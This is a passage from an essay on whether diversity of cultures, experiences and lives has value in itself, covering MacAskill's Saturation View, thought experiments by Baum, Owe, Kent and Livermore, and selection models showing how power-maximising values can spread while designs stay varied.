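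"Variety" in this model means a spread of skill, so the result doesn't directly show anything about a spread of values. The groups all end up with the same norm about how to use AI, and this shared norm keeps individual results varied. The model also leaves out a harm that worries Hanson, that stronger boundaries can stop good ideas from spreading between groups, because its agents learn the skill only from their own group however weak the boundary is. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying theory has little quantitative support from real data, that they assumed a single AI system, and that AI might speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety. They still recommend keeping boundaries between organisations and training varied models.

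### The assimilation machine

Cultures can also disappear because their members, or their members' parents, prefer something else. Cochlear implants, devices that let some deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, have raised this possibility for Deaf culture. Levy (2007) explains in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?* that for many Deaf people, deafness is a condition of belonging to a culture with its own language, art forms and values. About 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to Sparrow, so the culture depends on recruiting children whose families do not belong to it. If most of those parents choose implants and spoken language, the culture will eventually die out. In the meantime, its remaining members are worse off because they have fewer and fewer people to talk to in their first language.

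Neil Levy removed that complication in a 2002 thought experiment, which Baum and Owe discuss. An *assimilation machine* painlessly turns everyone in a disadvantaged minority, such as the Inuit or Aboriginal Australians, into members of the English-speaking liberal majority. They enter willingly and may well be better off afterwards. Nobody is left behind with no one to talk to, yet Levy thinks most of us would still feel that something bad had happened.

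BMJ's *Cochlear Implants and Minority Cultures* (2013) argues that the disappearance of a culture or language is unimportant in itself, and that we are no worse off now that nobody speaks Etruscan or performs Aztec sacrifices. Livermore, by contrast, would count diversity alongside individual welfare when assessing how well a world is going, which gives a reason to protect endangered ways of life.

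Levy concludes that diversity cannot fully explain the sense of loss. He borrows the argument from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who applied it to endangered species. Losing one of 5,000 equally common and completely different cultures reduces the effective number of cultures by 0.02%, whereas losing one of two would halve it. If the end of the Inuit way of life seems a grave loss even while thousands of other cultures remain, we must value something about that culture besides what it adds to the world's variety. Baum and Owe accept this, but point out that diversity can be worth something in itself even if it is not the only thing that makes a culture worth keeping.

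## Diversity of experiences

When a culture disappears, ways of feeling and noticing that nobody else shares may disappear with it. *Valuing Diversity* (Livermore, 2024) counts this as a loss in itself. In Livermore's theory, variety of experience is part of what makes a world good, while variety in genes, bodies or customs matters only for its effects. On this view, the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss, since they probably experienced the world very differently from modern humans.

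### Telling experiences apart

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill wrote from joint work with Christian Tarsney, suggests features that could distinguish types of experience. They include the kind of pleasure (joy, awe, cosiness), the sense it comes through, its complexity, what it represents, and perhaps how long it lasts. An experience's type doesn't depend on how much good it does the person who has it, so two moments of the same awe belong to one type even if one does more good.

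We also need to know how far apart the types are. Livermore thinks some comparisons are easy. For example, a horse's experiences are presumably more like a cat's than an octopus's. But such comparisons only rank how similar the types are, and a formula needs the distances between them.

Livermore suggests treating a life as a distribution over possible experiences and comparing lives by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts another. Suppose one person is calm 90% of the time and awed 10% of the time, and a second person has the opposite proportions. The first person's divergence from the second is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. But if the second person had never felt awe, that divergence would be infinite, even if the first had felt it only for a moment.

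The physicist Adrian Kent runs into the same difficulty with whole lives. Kent (2017) explains in *Replication Ethics* that if the possible lives form a space of limited size, a large enough population must contain near-copies. For example, if eleven points lie on a line of length 1, at least two of them are within 0.1 of each other. How large the population must be depends on how we measure the distance between lives, and Kent offers no satisfactory measure. He also warns that if a measure counted some living humans as near-copies, people could use it to dehumanise groups they dislike. He thinks it might be wise to treat any two people alive today as infinitely far apart, but then we could not use the measure to judge whether one human society has more varied experiences than another.

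We would also have to know which systems have experiences at all. Kent notes that consciousness might depend on what a system is made of as well as on how it is organised, so a perfect software copy of a brain might feel nothing. Even counting experiences could be ambiguous. If we imagine every wire in a computer divided lengthwise, we could describe the same machine as one computer or as several running in parallel, and it isn't clear whether this would change the number of experiences.

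We have no agreed way to measure how different future minds' experiences would be, or to test whether those minds would be conscious. Anyone who claims that a particular future would contain a wide variety of experiences is therefore guessing about both, and could be badly wrong if that future resembled the society Bostrom imagines, in which nobody is conscious. We can still ask how much such variety would be worth.

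### One life, copied many times

MacAskill compares two worlds. In *Variety*, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ in body, personality, interests and achievements. *Homogeneity* has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of whoever was best off in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite:

- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is the better world.
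- *Anonymity*: two worlds with the same number of people at each level of welfare are equally good.

Suppose that Variety contains three people, with welfare of 8, 9 and 10. If we raise the first two to 10 and leave all three lives as different as before, Pareto implies that the world is better. Homogeneity also has three people at 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the improved world, and therefore better than Variety.

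Both principles hold under nearly all well-known theories of how to compare populations, including the *total view*, on which the best world has the largest sum of welfare. MacAskill would restrict the principles to worlds that contain the same types. Raising everyone to 10 would still be an improvement, but the three varied lives at 10 would be better than three copies at 10.

New technology could turn this into a practical choice. Kent points out that scanning one brain and running the result a thousand times would probably cost much less than scanning a thousand brains. Livermore describes a society that sends frozen embryos to other stars, and can found more colonies if it splits the same million embryos into identical sets. Different colonies would be less risky, and colonists might value their own projects less if they knew of many near-copies. To set both reasons aside, Livermore stipulates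 that the identical colonies are numerous enough to outweigh the extra risk and that their inhabitants are indifferent to the copies. He still thinks there is some reason to choose the smaller number of different colonies.

### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, the value of a world depends on how much welfare it contains and on how widely that welfare is spread over the possible types of experience. In the Forethought draft, the value of a world is

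∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here s is a type of experience. I⁺(s) is the total positive welfare at that type, including some from very similar types, and I⁻(s) is the same for negative welfare. The function φ starts at 0 and rises more and more slowly towards a limit of 1. C(s) is the most that a type can contribute, and μ measures how much room different types take up. The integral adds up the contributions of all types. If there are only a few separate types, it becomes an ordinary sum.

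In a simple case, φ is the function f(x) = x/(1 + x), every type counts equally, and no welfare spills over from one type to another.

| How 100 units of welfare are spread | Value of the world |
|---|---|
| All in one type | 100/101 = 0.99 |
| Ten types, 10 units each | 10 × 10/11 = 9.09 |
| A hundred types, 1 unit each | 100 × 1/2 = 50 |

With this function, one unit of welfare in each of two types is worth exactly 1 in total, and no amount of welfare in a single type is worth that much.

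Without spillover between types, trivial differences would count for far too much. Suppose we divide the 100 units equally between two experiences that differ only in the shade of a distant curtain. If we treat them as unrelated types, the value nearly doubles, from 0.99 to 2 × 50/51 = 1.96. If each instead contributes fully to the other's total, both types have 100 units however we divide the welfare, so splitting it gains nothing. The spillover resembles Leinster and Cobbold's correction for similarity, and it requires the same missing table of distances.

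In small worlds, the theory gives almost the same results as the total view. MacAskill assumes that φ stays nearly linear until a region contains an enormous amount of welfare. If we replace f with x/(1 + x/10¹²), which has the same shape but levels off at a trillion, 100 units of welfare in one type are worth 99.99999999 and 100 units spread over ten types are worth 99.999999999. He also assumes that each experience affects only a tiny part of the space of types, so two small populations rarely overlap and we can add their values. Variety matters a great deal only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. No one has ever chosen between such worlds, so the evidence for the theory has to come from imagined cases.

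Unlike the effective numbers that ecologists use, the theory depends on amounts rather than shares. In the earlier example of two types growing at different rates, the slower type's holdings grew even though it lost nearly all of its share. If its welfare grew in proportion to its holdings, its contribution to the value of the world would have risen. Dominance does no harm in itself, although a dominant type may use resources that could have supported something new.

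The theory also sets a demanding standard for a good future. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill considers a future full of joyful and diverse lives, all descended from or inspired by human ones. If human-like experiences are only a small part of what is possible, such a future would achieve only a small fraction of the available value.

### What the ceiling does

One reason MacAskill limits how much each type of experience can contribute is to solve other problems. On the total view, for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better. Philosophers call this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. The Saturation View avoids it by assuming that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the space of types. One argument for this assumption is that some experiences, such as creative insight, do not come in barely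 pleasant forms. But MacAskill admits he also chose it because it gives the result he wants.

A ceiling also rules out reckless gambles. With ten types, the simple world could be worth at most 10. If we already had a world worth 9.09, risking everything for a better one would be wrong unless the chance of success was above 91%. On the total view, a one-in-a-billion chance could be worth taking if the prize was large enough.

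A reader of Forethought's newsletter summary of *The Saturation View* asks why the value of copies should have a limit, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but rises without limit. With ln(1 + x), 100 units spread evenly over ten types would be worth about 24, and a single type would need about 26 billion units to match that. Variety would be very valuable, but enough copies could outweigh it. Diminishing returns are therefore enough to give variety value, and the limit needs a separate defence, such as avoiding reckless gambles.

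### The value of a second copy

Kent considers N lives that run as software in sealed, unobserved computers. He distinguishes *replication inferiority*, the idea that N copies of one life are worth less than N different lives, from *replication futility*, the idea that the copies are together worth no more than a single one. He argues that if replication futility holds for exact copies, it must very nearly hold for copies in which one pixel of the visual field is briefly a different shade, because such a small change cannot add much value.

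Kent finds the inferiority intuition hard to escape, but his example also raises a fairness question. Alice, Bob and the other candidates are all dying, and running Alice's life many times would leave the others with no chance. Kent acknowledges that a sense of cosmic justice may explain part of the intuition. Livermore's colonists do not yet exist, so his example is better evidence about variety.

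In 2006, Bostrom discussed and rejected *Unification*, the idea that identical experiences are a single experience. On this view, a second copy of an experience adds nothing, but MacAskill observes that the copy would count in full if one background object were a different colour. The ideal future could therefore consist of a huge number of lives that differ only in trivial details.

| | A second exact copy | A nearly identical life |
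|---|---|---|
| Total view | Worth as much as the first | Worth as much as the first |
| Saturation View | Almost as much, but later copies add less and less | The same as an exact copy, or very nearly |
| Replication futility | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Unification with the total view | Nothing | As much as the first |
| Livermore's theory | More welfare, but no more diversity | More welfare and very little diversity |

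Livermore calls his theory *heteric welfarism*, from the Greek for "different". It counts the diversity of experiences alongside the amount of welfare and how fairly it is distributed. To measure diversity, he favours Weitzman's method, which adds up distances between types and ignores how common each type is. He leaves open how much welfare we should give up for more diversity, whereas choosing the shape of MacAskill's function φ fixes that trade-off.

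In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) supports the general principle that what something adds to the world depends on what else is there. One consequence would be that similar lives count for less. To test whether we believe this, Chappell asks us to imagine being a digital person who is about to split into 100 copies. Ninety-five will have the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. If we would rather improve the five than the 95, we are strongly committed to valuing difference. Chappell doesn't think the answer is obvious. He adds that we might care about the proportion of copies with each future without caring whether there are 100 copies or 1,000.

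Baum and Owe trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, through a 1983 article by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Aquinas wrote that an angel may be better than a stone, but it does not follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. Chappell also borrows an example from Hurka, in which a gallery of masterpieces gets worse when someone adds mediocre paintings. This example goes further than the Saturation View, on which adding a positive experience, however mediocre, never makes the world worse.

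### A capsule, a box and a genie

Baum and Owe use three thought experiments to test whether diversity has *intrinsic value*, or value in itself. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and humanity can save three objects in an indestructible space capsule. They would send a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups, even though nobody will ever see them. This preference might depend on the objects being the last relics of civilisation, so they also imagine three unknown kinds of object that never existed before, with a random process selecting what goes in the capsule. They still hope for one of each, and conclude that at least some diversity has intrinsic value.

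Baum and Owe then imagine a box that maximises the diversity of whatever we put in it and changes nothing else. If the whole human population went in, everyone might come out speaking one shared language and a second language of their own. Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount of diversity, but suspect that this comes from aesthetic taste or from the difficulty of imagining such complexity. They tentatively favour more diversity. They also think the pattern matters, and with 100 objects they would choose 80 to 90 types instead of 100, so that some types were more common than others.

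In the final thought experiment, a genie offers to rearrange the cosmos in whatever way is morally best. One option is to repeat the arrangement of matter that produces the most wellbeing. One of the two would use diversity only to break ties between equally good arrangements, while the other would give up a little wellbeing for it. They conclude that diversity is a weak intrinsic value compared with others.

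The genie's offer is on the scale at which the Saturation View differs most from the total view. If MacAskill is right, endless copies would lose almost all the value the cosmos could have had, while Baum and Owe would accept many copies if they produced more wellbeing. Baum and Owe acknowledge that their answers are the intuitions of two people, but the answers show that someone can value diversity for its own sake while giving it far less weight than MacAskill does. The capsule is also weak evidence about experiences. Nobody experiences the cup, the ball or the shoe, so on Livermore's theory it makes no difference which objects survive.

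### Is the preference really about variety?

People may dislike Homogeneity because variety is useful for learning or as insurance. Variety is also a sensible hedge if we don't know which experiences are best, since creating many kinds makes us more likely to include some of the best. MacAskill accepts both points but says that Homogeneity seems worse even allowing for them.

He argues mainly by comparing the world to a single life. He thinks most of us would not choose to relive our best moment forever, even if we were never bored. If variety matters within a life, it should matter at least somewhat across lives. But variety doesn't matter for everything within a life. *Population ethics and the value of variety* points out that eating the same ice cream again after forgetting it seems about as good as the first time, while a musician who forgot a song and wrote it again would have lost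 something. A commenter on that post adds that some people want to keep one religion all their lives. By the same reasoning, it would be better if everyone shared a religion, so the comparison can support sameness as well as variety.

Relationships may also explain some of the dislike of Homogeneity. A reader of the Forethought newsletter argues that copies of the best-off person would either have only copies of themselves for company or be deceived about their friends. If a good life includes relationships with different people, those copies could not be as well off as MacAskill supposes. Copying whole communities, as Kent and Livermore do, avoids this objection. A commenter on MacAskill's replies doesn't find endless copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied universe. If many people agree, much of the dislike of Homogeneity is about lonely or deceived lives, and less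 of it is about repetition.

### Copies who care about their own lives

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the added variety. *The Reified Referent* develops the point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In a second world, both have the meal. If the experiences are equally good, neither person has a reason to prefer either world, yet the world with the massage is better on the Saturation View. The post argues that only an imaginary spectator could be better off, and that we are wrong to count the spectator's boredom against real people.

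MacAskill replies that his claim was always about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art or nature has value in itself must also accept that a world can be better without being better for anyone. The critic would reject those values too. Inequality is a harder case for the objection, since people in sealed rooms don't feel inequality either. But as the critic's post points out, someone's life changes if we replace welfare levels of 2 and 10 with 6 and 6, whereas extra variety need not change how well anyone's life goes.

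Chappell answers that even the total view has to go beyond benefits to particular people. If we fail to create a happy population, nobody is worse off, so any reason to create it must be impersonal. A defender of the total view therefore can't dismiss variety just because nobody is better off for it, though this doesn't show that variety is an impersonal good.

The objection has more force when variety competes with large benefits to real people. The reader who raised the point about relationships also complains that one person's first chocolate sweet could matter more than bliss for many others, if their kind of bliss was already common. The simple function f has this implication. If a type already has 999 units of welfare, another 1,000 units raise its value by only 0.0005, while a thousandth of a unit in an empty type adds almost 0.001. MacAskill's gentler curve would let us rescue eleven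 identical people instead of ten different ones, which f would not, but it still leads to the same problem when the numbers are astronomical.

The Saturation View also implies that what we should do can depend on people we will never meet. Average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average welfare, faces a similar objection, that it seems absurd for the welfare of the ancient Egyptians to affect whether we ought to have children now. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces this objection to McMahan in 1981, and Derek Parfit later gave it its best-known form. On the Saturation View, the Egyptians would matter to this choice only if their experiences were extremely numerous and very similar to those our children would have. MacAskill argues that this is reasonable, because if history had already repeated Egyptian society trillions of times, we would have some reason to create something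 else.

An infinite universe is more of a problem, since it might already contain every type of experience infinitely many times. In that case, nothing we did could add any ordinary amount of value. MacAskill would deal with this by letting new experiences add infinitely small amounts, which could still break ties.

### Suffering

The theory is least convincing about bad experiences. If similar suffering also counts for less and less, adding more of it to a terrible world does little harm. With f, 99 units of one type of suffering have a value of −0.99, and another 100 units lower it only to −0.995. A new kind of pleasure worth a hundredth of a unit adds 0.0099, which more than offsets those extra 100 units. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest argument against his view. Chappell finds it disconcerting that, similarly, if hens in factory farms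 have nearly identical experiences, their suffering would matter less than we might expect.

MacAskill could instead count all suffering in full while keeping the ceiling on good. In the simple world with ten types, 11 units of mild discomfort would then outweigh any amount of happiness. A tiny chance of enough suffering could also dominate every decision, the kind of gamble the ceiling was meant to prevent. MacAskill thinks any theory must count some suffering at less than its full weight, accept such gambles, or stop maximising expected value.

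It is also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than one with a single kind, and Baum and Owe tentatively agree. Livermore would count suffering the same whether it is common or rare, and value diversity only among positive experiences. MacAskill suggests that his theory could treat all suffering as one type, so many kinds of torture would be no worse than the same amount of one kind. But if the total harm from that type were still limited, each kind of suffering would make the others count for less.

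### A condition of value or a part of it

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees with MacAskill that varied lives are better than copies but argues that he misunderstands why. Drawing on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, it argues that people develop by meeting others who live differently, and learn what is worth wanting by trying it. This knowledge is scattered among families, traders and communities, and no planner can collect it. Variety is therefore a condition for discovering and creating value, rather than itself one of the things that make a future good.

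The institute also objects to drawing up a fixed map of experiences in advance, because the people whose discoveries would correct it have not yet been born. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the Saturation View to plan a future. MacAskill says he chose the map's structure to fit moral judgements, without independent evidence of how similar experiences are. But the theory could still be right about what makes worlds good, even if nobody should use it to plan one.

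Variety could also be both a condition of value and a part of it. Suppose that people had finished experimenting and learned everything they could from one another's ways of life, and then all chose the same excellent life. MacAskill's argument would give them a reason to regret this, but the institute's would not. Mill might reply that people differ too much for one life to suit everyone. That would be a reason to expect variety to last among humans, but perhaps not among minds whose makers can design them to enjoy the same things.

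### Experiences or whole lives

A world may count as varied or not depending on whether we compare experiences or lives. Livermore imagines two worlds, each with three people who have three experiences each. The experiences are of types X, Y and Z, and all are equally good.

| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

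Each type of experience occurs three times in each world. Suppose each experience is worth one unit. If we apply f to experiences, both worlds are worth 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. If we apply f to lives and treat different lives as unrelated types, Left World is still worth 2.25, but Right World is worth only 0.9 because it contains a single type of life with nine units.

Livermore prefers to compare lives, because it is hard to isolate a single indivisible experience from everything around it. MacAskill leans towards experiences. If lives were the unit, we would have reason to help people with unusual lives before people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people were worse off and we could help them more. The choice between the two units affects several of the results above:

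- The claim that barely good things come in few varieties is much more plausible for experiences. A life that is barely worth living could contain every kind of joy, cancelled out by nearly as much misery.
- For the same reason, the version of the Saturation View that counts experiences does not rule out a vast population of such lives being better than a smaller, happier one. MacAskill doesn't find that conclusion repugnant.
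- The argument from our own preference for a varied life directly supports variety of experiences. It supports variety of lives only if we also think that what is good within one life is good across many.
- A world of identical people who each have a wide range of experiences could score very well by experiences and very badly by lives.

The proof that Pareto and Anonymity favour copies holds whether we count experiences or lives, and the "cheap suffering" problem arises either way.

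### Choosing the same best life

People who were free to choose their own lives might not produce the variety that MacAskill values. Suppose ten people can each choose either the best possible life, worth 10 units, or a life unlike any of the others', worth 9. If all choose the best life, total welfare is 100 units, all in one type of life, and the world's value under f is 0.99. If each chooses a different life, total welfare falls to 90 units, but the world's value rises to 10 × 9/10 = 9. With the gentler curve, giving up one unit each would not be worthwhile for ten people, though it could be for an astronomical population.

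MacAskill therefore suggests that variety could be a *moral public good*, something people want to exist but none of them has enough reason to provide alone. Rival powers could have the same problem if each gave its citizens the best life it knew of. To get more variety, they would have to agree to live differently from one another, or a singleton would have to arrange it.

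## When selection keeps some kinds of diversity and removes others

Each competing agent has a design, terminal values, customs and experiences. If it does well, all of these may become more common, including those that did not contribute to its success. Competition's effect on one kind of diversity can therefore depend on its effect on the others, so we need a model in which each agent has several traits.

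Suppose each agent has a list of traits, and its successors inherit the whole list apart from occasional changes. Only some of these traits affect how many successors an agent leaves. Biologists use models like this for genes, and much of what they have learned applies here.

### Four fates of a trait

If one version of a trait always grows faster than the others, it takes over and variety falls. This is *directional selection*. In slides for a seminar on evolution, Good gives a simple equation for how a type's share of the population changes. Let f be the share with the faster-growing version, s its growth advantage per generation, and N the number of agents. In one generation, selection raises f by about

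s f(1 − f)

and chance moves it up or down by about

√(f(1 − f)/N)

When a population is evenly split between two types, a 1% advantage raises the favored type's share by a quarter of a percentage point per generation. Chance typically shifts that share by 5 points among 100 agents but by only 0.05 points among a million. Chance can therefore outweigh a small advantage in a small population, but seldom does in a large one.

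A *neutral* trait has no effect on growth. It still loses variety, because some agents happen to leave more successors than others, but the loss is very slow in a large population. Among N agents, the probability that two randomly chosen agents have different versions of the trait halves about every 0.7N generations, or about every 700,000 generations for a million agents.

Variety lasts when each version does better as it becomes rarer, or when each has its own niche. Competition can restore this kind of variety. In a long-running laboratory experiment with *E. coli*, the LTEE, some communities contain two types that coexist because each has an advantage when rare. When researchers isolated one of the types, it split into two coexisting types again. Whether variety lasts can also depend on which other strains are present. In the experiment in *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain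 diversity in the mammalian gut*, researchers introduced a strain of *E. coli* into mice. New types formed and coexisted for more than 6,000 generations in mice with no resident strain, but one successful mutant after another took over in mice that had one.

Finally, a trait can be *linked* to another that selection favours. Suppose the inventor of a better engine is a monarchist and teaches only her successors how to build it. Monarchism will spread with the engine, although it doesn't improve the engine's performance.

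### Copying an agent or borrowing a part

The main model in *Gene-specific selective sweeps in bacteria and archaea caused by negative frequency-dependent selection* (Takeuchi, Cordero and colleagues, 2015) combines all of these processes except chance. Its microbes have one gene that can acquire a 1% growth advantage, several genes that determine which viruses can infect them, and a neutral gene with two equally common variants. Viruses do best against common types, so they keep many types of microbe alive, 1,024 in most simulations. The improved gene first appears in a single type. The researchers let it spread to 99% of the population and then measured how much variation remained in the neutral gene.

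Whether neutral variety survives depends on how the improved gene spreads to other types. Microbes can pick up genes from one another. If a microbe of another type picks up the improved gene, it keeps its own neutral gene, and neutral variety survives. But if descendants of the first improved microbe instead pick up new virus-resistance genes, they become other types while keeping their neutral gene, and the other neutral variant disappears.

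Takeuchi and colleagues found that neutral variety can survive even when resistance genes move between microbes much more often than other genes do. This requires at least two resistance genes and a low overall rate of exchange, so that a microbe needs two rare events to turn into most other resistance types but only one to acquire the improvement. Selection by the viruses must also be much stronger than selection for the improvement. In the model, the viruses can reduce a microbe's fitness by up to 10%.

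Something similar could happen with powers and their customs. A country that licenses its rival's engine can keep its own language and gods, but if the rival's descendants settle its territory, they will probably bring theirs. Differences that don't affect growth should therefore last longer where improvements spread without the rest of the culture they came from. This doesn't protect a value that slows growth, because selection still works against it.

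### The response equation

Many traits vary by degree, such as patience or the strength of a desire. For these, biologists use the equation

Δz̄ = Gβ

which Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, derives from the simpler rule that breeders use for a single trait. Its terms are:

- Δz̄ lists the change in the average of each trait from one generation to the next.
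- β is the *selection gradient*. For each trait, it gives the change in an agent's relative success when that trait rises by one unit and the other traits stay fixed.
- G is the *covariance matrix*, a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each trait, counting only differences that successors inherit. The other entries give the covariance of each pair of traits, or how far agents tend to inherit them together.

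With two traits, the equation becomes

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₂₂β₂ + G₁₂β₁

The first term on each line is the direct response to selection on that line's trait, and the second is the indirect response to selection on the other trait.

Let the first trait be how fast an agent builds and the second how much it cares about gardens. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, because fast builders tend to care less. If β₁ is 0.1 and β₂ is 0, average speed rises by 0.1 in one generation and average care falls by 0.05, even though selection doesn't act directly on care. If the covariance were zero, care would stay the same. It would also stay the same if everyone cared equally, because selection would have no differences in care to act on.

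LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives an example from Darwin's finches. Of the 634 medium ground finches that researchers measured in 1976, 15% survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds with deeper and, if anything, slightly shorter bills. But the next generation's bills were about 3% longer on average, because birds that inherit heavy bodies and deep bills nearly always inherit long bills too.

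According to Walsh (2016), the starting variances in the equation usually predict a few generations well but have essentially no predictive power in the long run, because selection changes the variances. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* points out that the equation's standard form also assumes that heritable values follow a bell curve. The equation also predicts averages, which can conceal diversity. For example, if half of all agents have wheels and half have legs, no agent has the average design.

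Selection can also act on combinations of traits. In another of LibreTexts' examples, a biologist released hundreds of young garter snakes after recording how striped each one was and how often it reversed direction when fleeing. Neither trait alone had a significant effect on survival. The snakes that survived best were striped ones that fled straight and plain ones that reversed often. Suppose that all four combinations start equally common and only these two survive. The effective number stays at 2 for pattern and 2 for behaviour, but falls from 4 to 2 for combinations. According to Svensson (2023), field biologists typically measured selection one trait at a time until a 1983 paper by Lande and Arnold, and that method would have missed this effect. Agents could likewise keep all their designs and values while losing most of the ways of combining them.

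### Two niches and one winning value

Suppose that agents can live only on the seabed or in the mountains. Swimmers can't work in the mountains and climbers can't work on the seabed, so each niche needs its own design. Each has room for a million agents. At the start, half of the agents in each niche want gardens for their own sake, and the other half have power-maximising values. The gardeners spend part of their income on gardens, so the power-maximisers grow 1% faster per period. (If the strategy-stealing assumption held, the gardeners could avoid this handicap.)

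After t periods, each niche contains 1.01^t power-maximisers for every gardener.

| Periods | Power-maximisers per gardener | Effective number of designs (q = 2) | Effective number of terminal values (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 500 | 145 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | About 21,000 | 2 | 1.0001 |

After 1,000 periods, only about 48 gardeners are left in each niche, while the swimmers and climbers are as common as ever. Someone who compared their bodies, tools and working methods would find no loss of diversity.

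Even if power-maximisers started as one agent in a thousand rather than half the population, they would outnumber the gardeners by 21 to 1 after 1,000 periods, and by about 440,000 to 1 after 2,000. Some gardeners could remain if power-maximisers' successors sometimes took up gardening. If one in 10,000 of those successors did so in each period, the gardeners' share would settle at about 1%.

Bacteria in the cow's rumen seem to have gone through something similar. *Differential carbon utilization enables co-existence of recently speciated Campylobacteraceae* describes two closely related populations that appear to occupy separate niches. Genomes differ at less than 0.4% of positions within a population and about 3.4% between populations. The researchers infer that successful genomes took over within each niche but did not displace those in the other. This supports the general pattern that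 variety survives between niches and disappears within them. In the example of the swimmers and climbers, the loss of variety goes further because the same value wins in both places.

For that to happen, power-maximising values must either reach both niches or arise in each separately. Biologists distinguish a "hard" sweep, in which the descendants of a single mutant take over, from a "soft" sweep, in which several lineages with the advantage spread at the same time. *Simple Phenotypic Sweeps Hide Complex Genetic Changes in Populations* explains that a hard sweep can also eliminate other ancestral variation. A soft sweep can leave much more of that variation in place, so a soft sweep towards power would be particularly hard to notice. If ten peoples each came to want power for its own sake, their languages, bodies and festivals could all survive while their goals became the same.

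### One niche and many ends

Now suppose there is only one niche, where swimmers grow 1% faster than climbers, and that terminal values have no effect on growth. Half of the agents of each design want gardens and half want monuments. After 1,000 periods, swimmers outnumber climbers by about 21,000 to 1, but the population is still evenly divided between gardens and monuments. The effective number of designs has fallen from 2 to almost exactly 1, while the effective number of terminal values is still 2, so an observer could not infer from the agents' similar designs that they want the same things.

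The two values remain equally common only because they were evenly spread across the designs. Suppose instead that 90% of swimmers and 10% of climbers wanted gardens. The two values would begin equally common, but after the swimmers took over, 90% of the population would want gardens and the effective number of values would be about 1.2. If every swimmer wanted gardens, monuments would almost vanish. Climbers could prevent this by buying swimming bodies and keeping their own values, much as microbes can acquire an improved gene and keep the rest of their genome.

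### Complexity without good lives

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which competition produces increasingly complex agents while valuable experience disappears. He uses them to undermine confidence that evolution will keep leading in good directions, and doesn't claim that either will happen.

In the scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", people scan their brains and run the scans as software. These *uploads* learn to divide their minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so standards spread. An upload can hire a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one that makes decisions about its personal life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they lose out to more efficient competitors. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, treats our inability to outsource our thinking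 as a limit that technology may remove.

The resulting economy might contain many kinds of modules, including some that translate between standards, and vast colonies of modules. It could have far more designs than the present world but no conscious experience. Bostrom compares such colonies to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for their human members.

The scenario depends on modules from different minds working well together. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the module that makes decisions. In that case, bundles roughly as capable as a human mind could be the most efficient. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no strong reason to expect it, since the way human minds are arranged may be best only for human brains.

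In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but have no time for friendship, jokes, dancing or anything else people enjoy for its own sake. They do drab, repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging whether they would suffer by imagining how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw the people we love. Minds selected for the work might enjoy it. But if they all enjoyed it in the same way, there could be a great deal of welfare with very little variety of experience.

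Humans and many animals spend effort on things with no obvious practical use. One explanation is that these activities are hard to fake, so they show others that an individual is healthy, skilled or rich. Play and consciousness might survive in the future for the same reason. Bostrom has several doubts about this. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which software doesn't need in order to reproduce. An auditor might also be able to inspect an agent directly, just as a bank asks for financial records instead of judging a customer by their watch. And some displays are worth little in themselves, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed enormous amounts of wealth.

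Both of Bostrom's senses of "outcompeted" can apply to the seabed and the mountains. The gardeners nearly die out if each niche has a fixed capacity, but they may only become a smaller share of the population if the niches keep expanding. Bostrom regards even this as a disaster, because the competitors take resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the gardeners could protect their property forever.

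A society could try to create a niche for conscious agents by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own functions. Similarly, a tax that removed the power-maximisers' 1% advantage would let the gardeners keep their share. But Bostrom argues that one power among many could not keep such a policy going. The policy would stop selection among the power's own citizens, but the power would still face selection among powers. Suppose the tax makes its economy grow 1% more slowly per period than an untaxed neighbour's. If they start out equal, the neighbour's economy will be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 periods.

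### Would consciousness survive?

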